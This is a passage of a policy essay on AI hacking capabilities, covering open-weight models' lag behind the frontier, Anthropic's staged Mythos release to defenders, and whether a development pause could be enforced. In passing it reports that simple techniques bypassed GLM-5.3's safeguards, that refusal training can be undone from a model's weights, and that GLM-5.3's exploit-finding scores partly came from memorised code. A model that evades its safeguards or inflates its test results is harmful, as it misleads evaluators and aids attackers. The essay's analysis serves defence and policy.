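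This may help explain why the PHP flaws had not led to mass break-ins by 26 October, although one researcher had recorded successful attacks on decoy servers. Hacktron also offers a simpler explanation, that stolen data is hard to sell and criminals risk prison. One trial with one flaw isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The gap looked smaller when the evaluation company Vals tested models on two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report, a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of objectives and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73%. An attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek's model and $17–46 with OpenAI's. In the harder network, where the attacker had to cross from one company into another, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21.

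Slowing AI development would do little about routine attacks on unpatched or poorly defended systems, but it could delay the point when any criminal can adapt a difficult attack to a new target in an afternoon.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, so the gap in general ability does not seem to be closing.

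AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. AISI matches each open-weight model with a closed model that performs about as well, then counts the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives that result less weight because it has few such networks. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not tune its set-up to maximise their performance.

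Estimates for the newer GLM-5.3 fall in the same range:

- Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, use a separate index for hacking. Epoch AI built that index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack.
- The US standards agency NIST put the lag at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.
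- On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", about five months after Anthropic announced it. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In the company's tests GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos.

SC Media UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic had expected many other companies to develop models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. At least one such model arrived sooner.

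A lag expressed in months hides large differences between skills. Kimi K3, released in July, completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by UK AISI and NIST's AI testing centre, also describes 41 tasks that involve attacking part of the Chrome browser. The leading models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of these on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

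Some scores may also be too high. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that code memorised in training played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also use memorised code, so the effect on the gap between open and closed models is unclear.

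In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate continues and open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can. If the lag is seven months, it can handle tasks 2.8 times as long.

### How much time defenders have

A simple sum gives the time defenders have before attackers can freely use a comparable model:

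defenders' time = months of staged release + months from general release until an open-weight model catches up

Suppose a company gives a model to selected defenders for two months, then releases it to everyone, and an open-weight model matches it five months later. The defenders have seven months before attackers can use a model this capable. This assumes that the company's safeguards prevent attackers from misusing the model after its general release, and that open-weight developers make no progress towards matching it during the staged release. If they do make progress, and match it five months after the staged release began, the defenders have only five months.

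Anthropic's Project Glasswing came closer to the shorter figure. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 for a small group of firms and said it would not make the model generally available. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) notes that the launch partners were already using it in March. They therefore had the model for about five months before GLM-5.3 followed in August.

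The table compares five months with how long defensive work has taken. The last column adds a one-year slowdown, assuming it also slows open-weight developers.

| Work | Time taken | Possible in 5 months? | Possible in 17 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a known flaw | 8 days with the British government's service, down from 50; median of 43 days in Verizon's data | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrite a system's main software | 18 months for much of the HACMS quadcopter | No | Almost |
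| Prove a component with AI | 4 weeks for Signal; about 14 months planned for ARIA's teams | Only with a well-understood specification | Yes, if it is small |
| Get most users to adopt a replacement | Usually years | No | Seldom |

Five months is plenty of time to fix one known flaw, but defenders first have to find the flaws, and the number of known ones is growing quickly. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Publishing a fix also starts a race between attackers exploiting the flaw and users installing the update. In the Firefox test, GLM-5.3 built its attacks before users could have installed the update, so even an eight-day repair would have come too late for some of them. Extra months won't solve this problem unless developers use them to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering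 it. The time is more useful for rewriting a component or proving it correct, because this removes many flaws at once.

Whether a slowdown would give defenders more time depends on how open-weight developers make progress. Suppose American companies would release their next generation of models in month 4 and open-weight models would match it in month 9, giving defenders a five-month head start. A one-year pause that binds only American companies would move their release to month 16. If open-weight developers advance mainly by copying frontier models, they would catch up in month 21, and attackers would have to wait an extra year.

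If open-weight developers could make the same progress alone, they would still do so in month 9, before the American companies. Everyone could download the new model that day, so defenders would lose their five-month head start.

The truth probably lies between these cases. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and Hacktron expects more attacks that try to extract abilities from leading models this way. That suggests leading models are worth copying, but it doesn't show how slowly other developers would advance without them.

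Delaying the release of an open-weight model would be more direct. Each month of delay gives defenders another month, during which frontier companies can keep improving their defensive tools. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks for extra safety tests, according to The Straits Times. If it had waited five months, Glasswing's partners would have had twice as much time.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

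Glasswing is the best test so far of giving defenders a model first. Anthropic chose 13 large American firms, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, to use Mythos Preview on their own and open-source software. Mosk compared the flaws these firms disclosed with those disclosed by Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

Flaw disclosures by the firms chosen for access to the model more than doubled relative to those by the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%, and the chosen firms took no longer than before to fix flaws that people reported. Outside researchers, who earn bounties for finding flaws, did not have access to the model. Those who had worked only on the chosen firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it, but found about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.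 The programme may therefore have helped companies that never had access to the model.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the chosen firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, but Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws. Growth in disclosures can lower the share even if attacks don't decline. If disclosures rise 2.2-fold and the number of exploited flaws stays the same, the share drops by about 55%, which is most of the fall in the study.

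The study is therefore good evidence that publishing so many more flaws did not cause a matching rise in attacks, and weak evidence that attacks fell. The programme may still have prevented later attacks, because some of the flaws defenders found might otherwise have stayed open for years. The data also do not show whether users installed the fixes.

The size of the increase depends on the comparison group. A social-media post quoted by Mediafax puts it at about 120% relative to Chinese firms, but only about 40% relative to 26 large firms from other countries. Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, and Anthropic did not choose its partners at random.

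Even the larger figure would not be evidence for a pause, because it measures the benefit of having a more capable model before most other people do. A pause that began before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview would have prevented that benefit.

### OpenAI's limits and the training pauses

OpenAI similarly delayed GPT-6 Astra and limited the hacking features that ordinary customers could use. Vetted researchers in its Daybreak programme had a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

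These limits delayed public access to features, not the model's development, and no public study has measured their effect on attacks. The usual government tests can't measure it either, because testers often switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of cases but failed against those on Claude models. However, Anthropic ran these tests, which included its own models, and determined attackers would not stop at simple techniques.

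OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training during 2026, and Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Such pauses delay only a company's own future models, and its rivals may release comparable models anyway. If every leading company waited six weeks, the hacking tasks that the best models could complete at any given date would be about 18% shorter, assuming the length of such tasks doubles every 4.7 months.

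Any effect of these pauses on attacks would be very hard to detect. In Glasswing, some firms had the model and others did not, so Mosk could compare them. A pause in training changes the available models for everyone at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group.

### What defenders would lose

Leading AI systems produced the most impressive proofs of 2026, including those in DeepMind's work on Signal and the $467 verification of curve25519-dalek. Engineers would still have these systems during a pause, so it would mainly hold back later proofs of larger programs. It would also slow the search for flaws. Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered*, a post about its own search for bugs, that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", though few open-source projects have Mozilla's resources.

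Restricting only the features that help attackers would avoid much of this loss. An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it, but someone proving that a program is safe doesn't need exploits. A company could therefore allow its model to write proofs but not exploits. The model would still help some attackers, because a failed proof often points to a flaw.

Restrictions on AI would also hurt defenders, who use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real and to decide which flaws to fix first. Giving access only to vetted users solves this for large companies, but about 7,200 outside people and teams received credit for finding at least one flaw in 2024, and a company would struggle to vet them all. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's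 agents.

Limits on features also work only while the developer controls the model. AISI warns that people who have a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

### Enforcing a slowdown

The American and Chinese governments both reacted badly to Amodei's call for pacing in September. President Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, doubted that restrictions could last until China, the United States and the leading companies negotiated together, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

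China rejected a plan meant to keep it behind, so its response is weaker evidence against an agreement than it looks. It might respond differently to equal limits, or to an offer of something it lacks. For example, Chinese companies could get early access to defensive models in return for delaying the release of their open-weight models. Anthropic's current terms rule out such access, and American officials would worry about giving a rival better tools for attack.

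The United States has some ability to act alone because of where computing power is located. Since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. An American limit would therefore cover much of the hardware for training frontier models. But Z.ai has built a model that trails the frontier by only a few months, despite China's small share of computing power.

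The advantage would also shrink over time. The computing power the world adds each quarter is doubling every nine months. If that continued for 27 months, quarterly additions would grow eightfold. A country that received a tenth of them would then be adding 80% as much each quarter as the whole world adds now.

An international agreement would need ways to detect cheating. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors must check that a country's declared computing is what it claims to be, and that it has no undeclared data centres. They could draw on six sources of evidence:

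- security features in the chips that record what the chips do
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

States could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could evade the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

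The plan covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors might detect the training of a frontier model, but would not notice a criminal running a downloaded one. The DeepSeek attempts in Vals' test, which cost $2–3 each, used far too little computing power for inspectors to notice.

Domestic rules have a similar gap. The White House's voluntary testing framework leaves out open-weight models, according to The Next Web. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that these models had made the dispute over access to Mythos irrelevant. Hacktron's test suggests this overstated the point, because four months later the restricted models could still carry out an attack that the open-weight ones could not.

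### When an imperfect delay is worth having

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that a pause can be worthwhile without stopping every developer. Suppose the next generation of models would add £10bn to a year's losses from attacks, and a one-year pause has a 30% chance of holding back open-weight developers as well. The pause would then reduce expected losses by £3bn. If it also delayed defensive tools that would have prevented £2bn of losses, it would still save £1bn overall. If the chance were only 10%, the pause would increase expected losses by £1bn. These figures are invented, but they show that even a fairly unreliable pause can reduce expected losses if delaying defensive tools does little harm.

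The most important condition for a slowdown to reduce cyber risk is that it reaches the leading open-weight developers, or at least delays the release of their models' weights. If it applies only to closed American models, it may use up the defenders' head start while barely slowing attackers.

Defenders also need access to the best existing models throughout the delay, and money for work that takes months. If hospitals and open-source projects carried on as before, a year's delay would only postpone the same attacks. Governments would have to choose which components to rewrite or verify before the pause began, because hiring a team and agreeing on a specification could otherwise take up much of the year.

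A pause also needs a plan for how it ends. If companies kept doing research during the pause and then released everything at once, defenders would face a larger jump in attackers' abilities than they would have without a pause. Releasing the new models in stages, starting with defenders, would reduce that danger.
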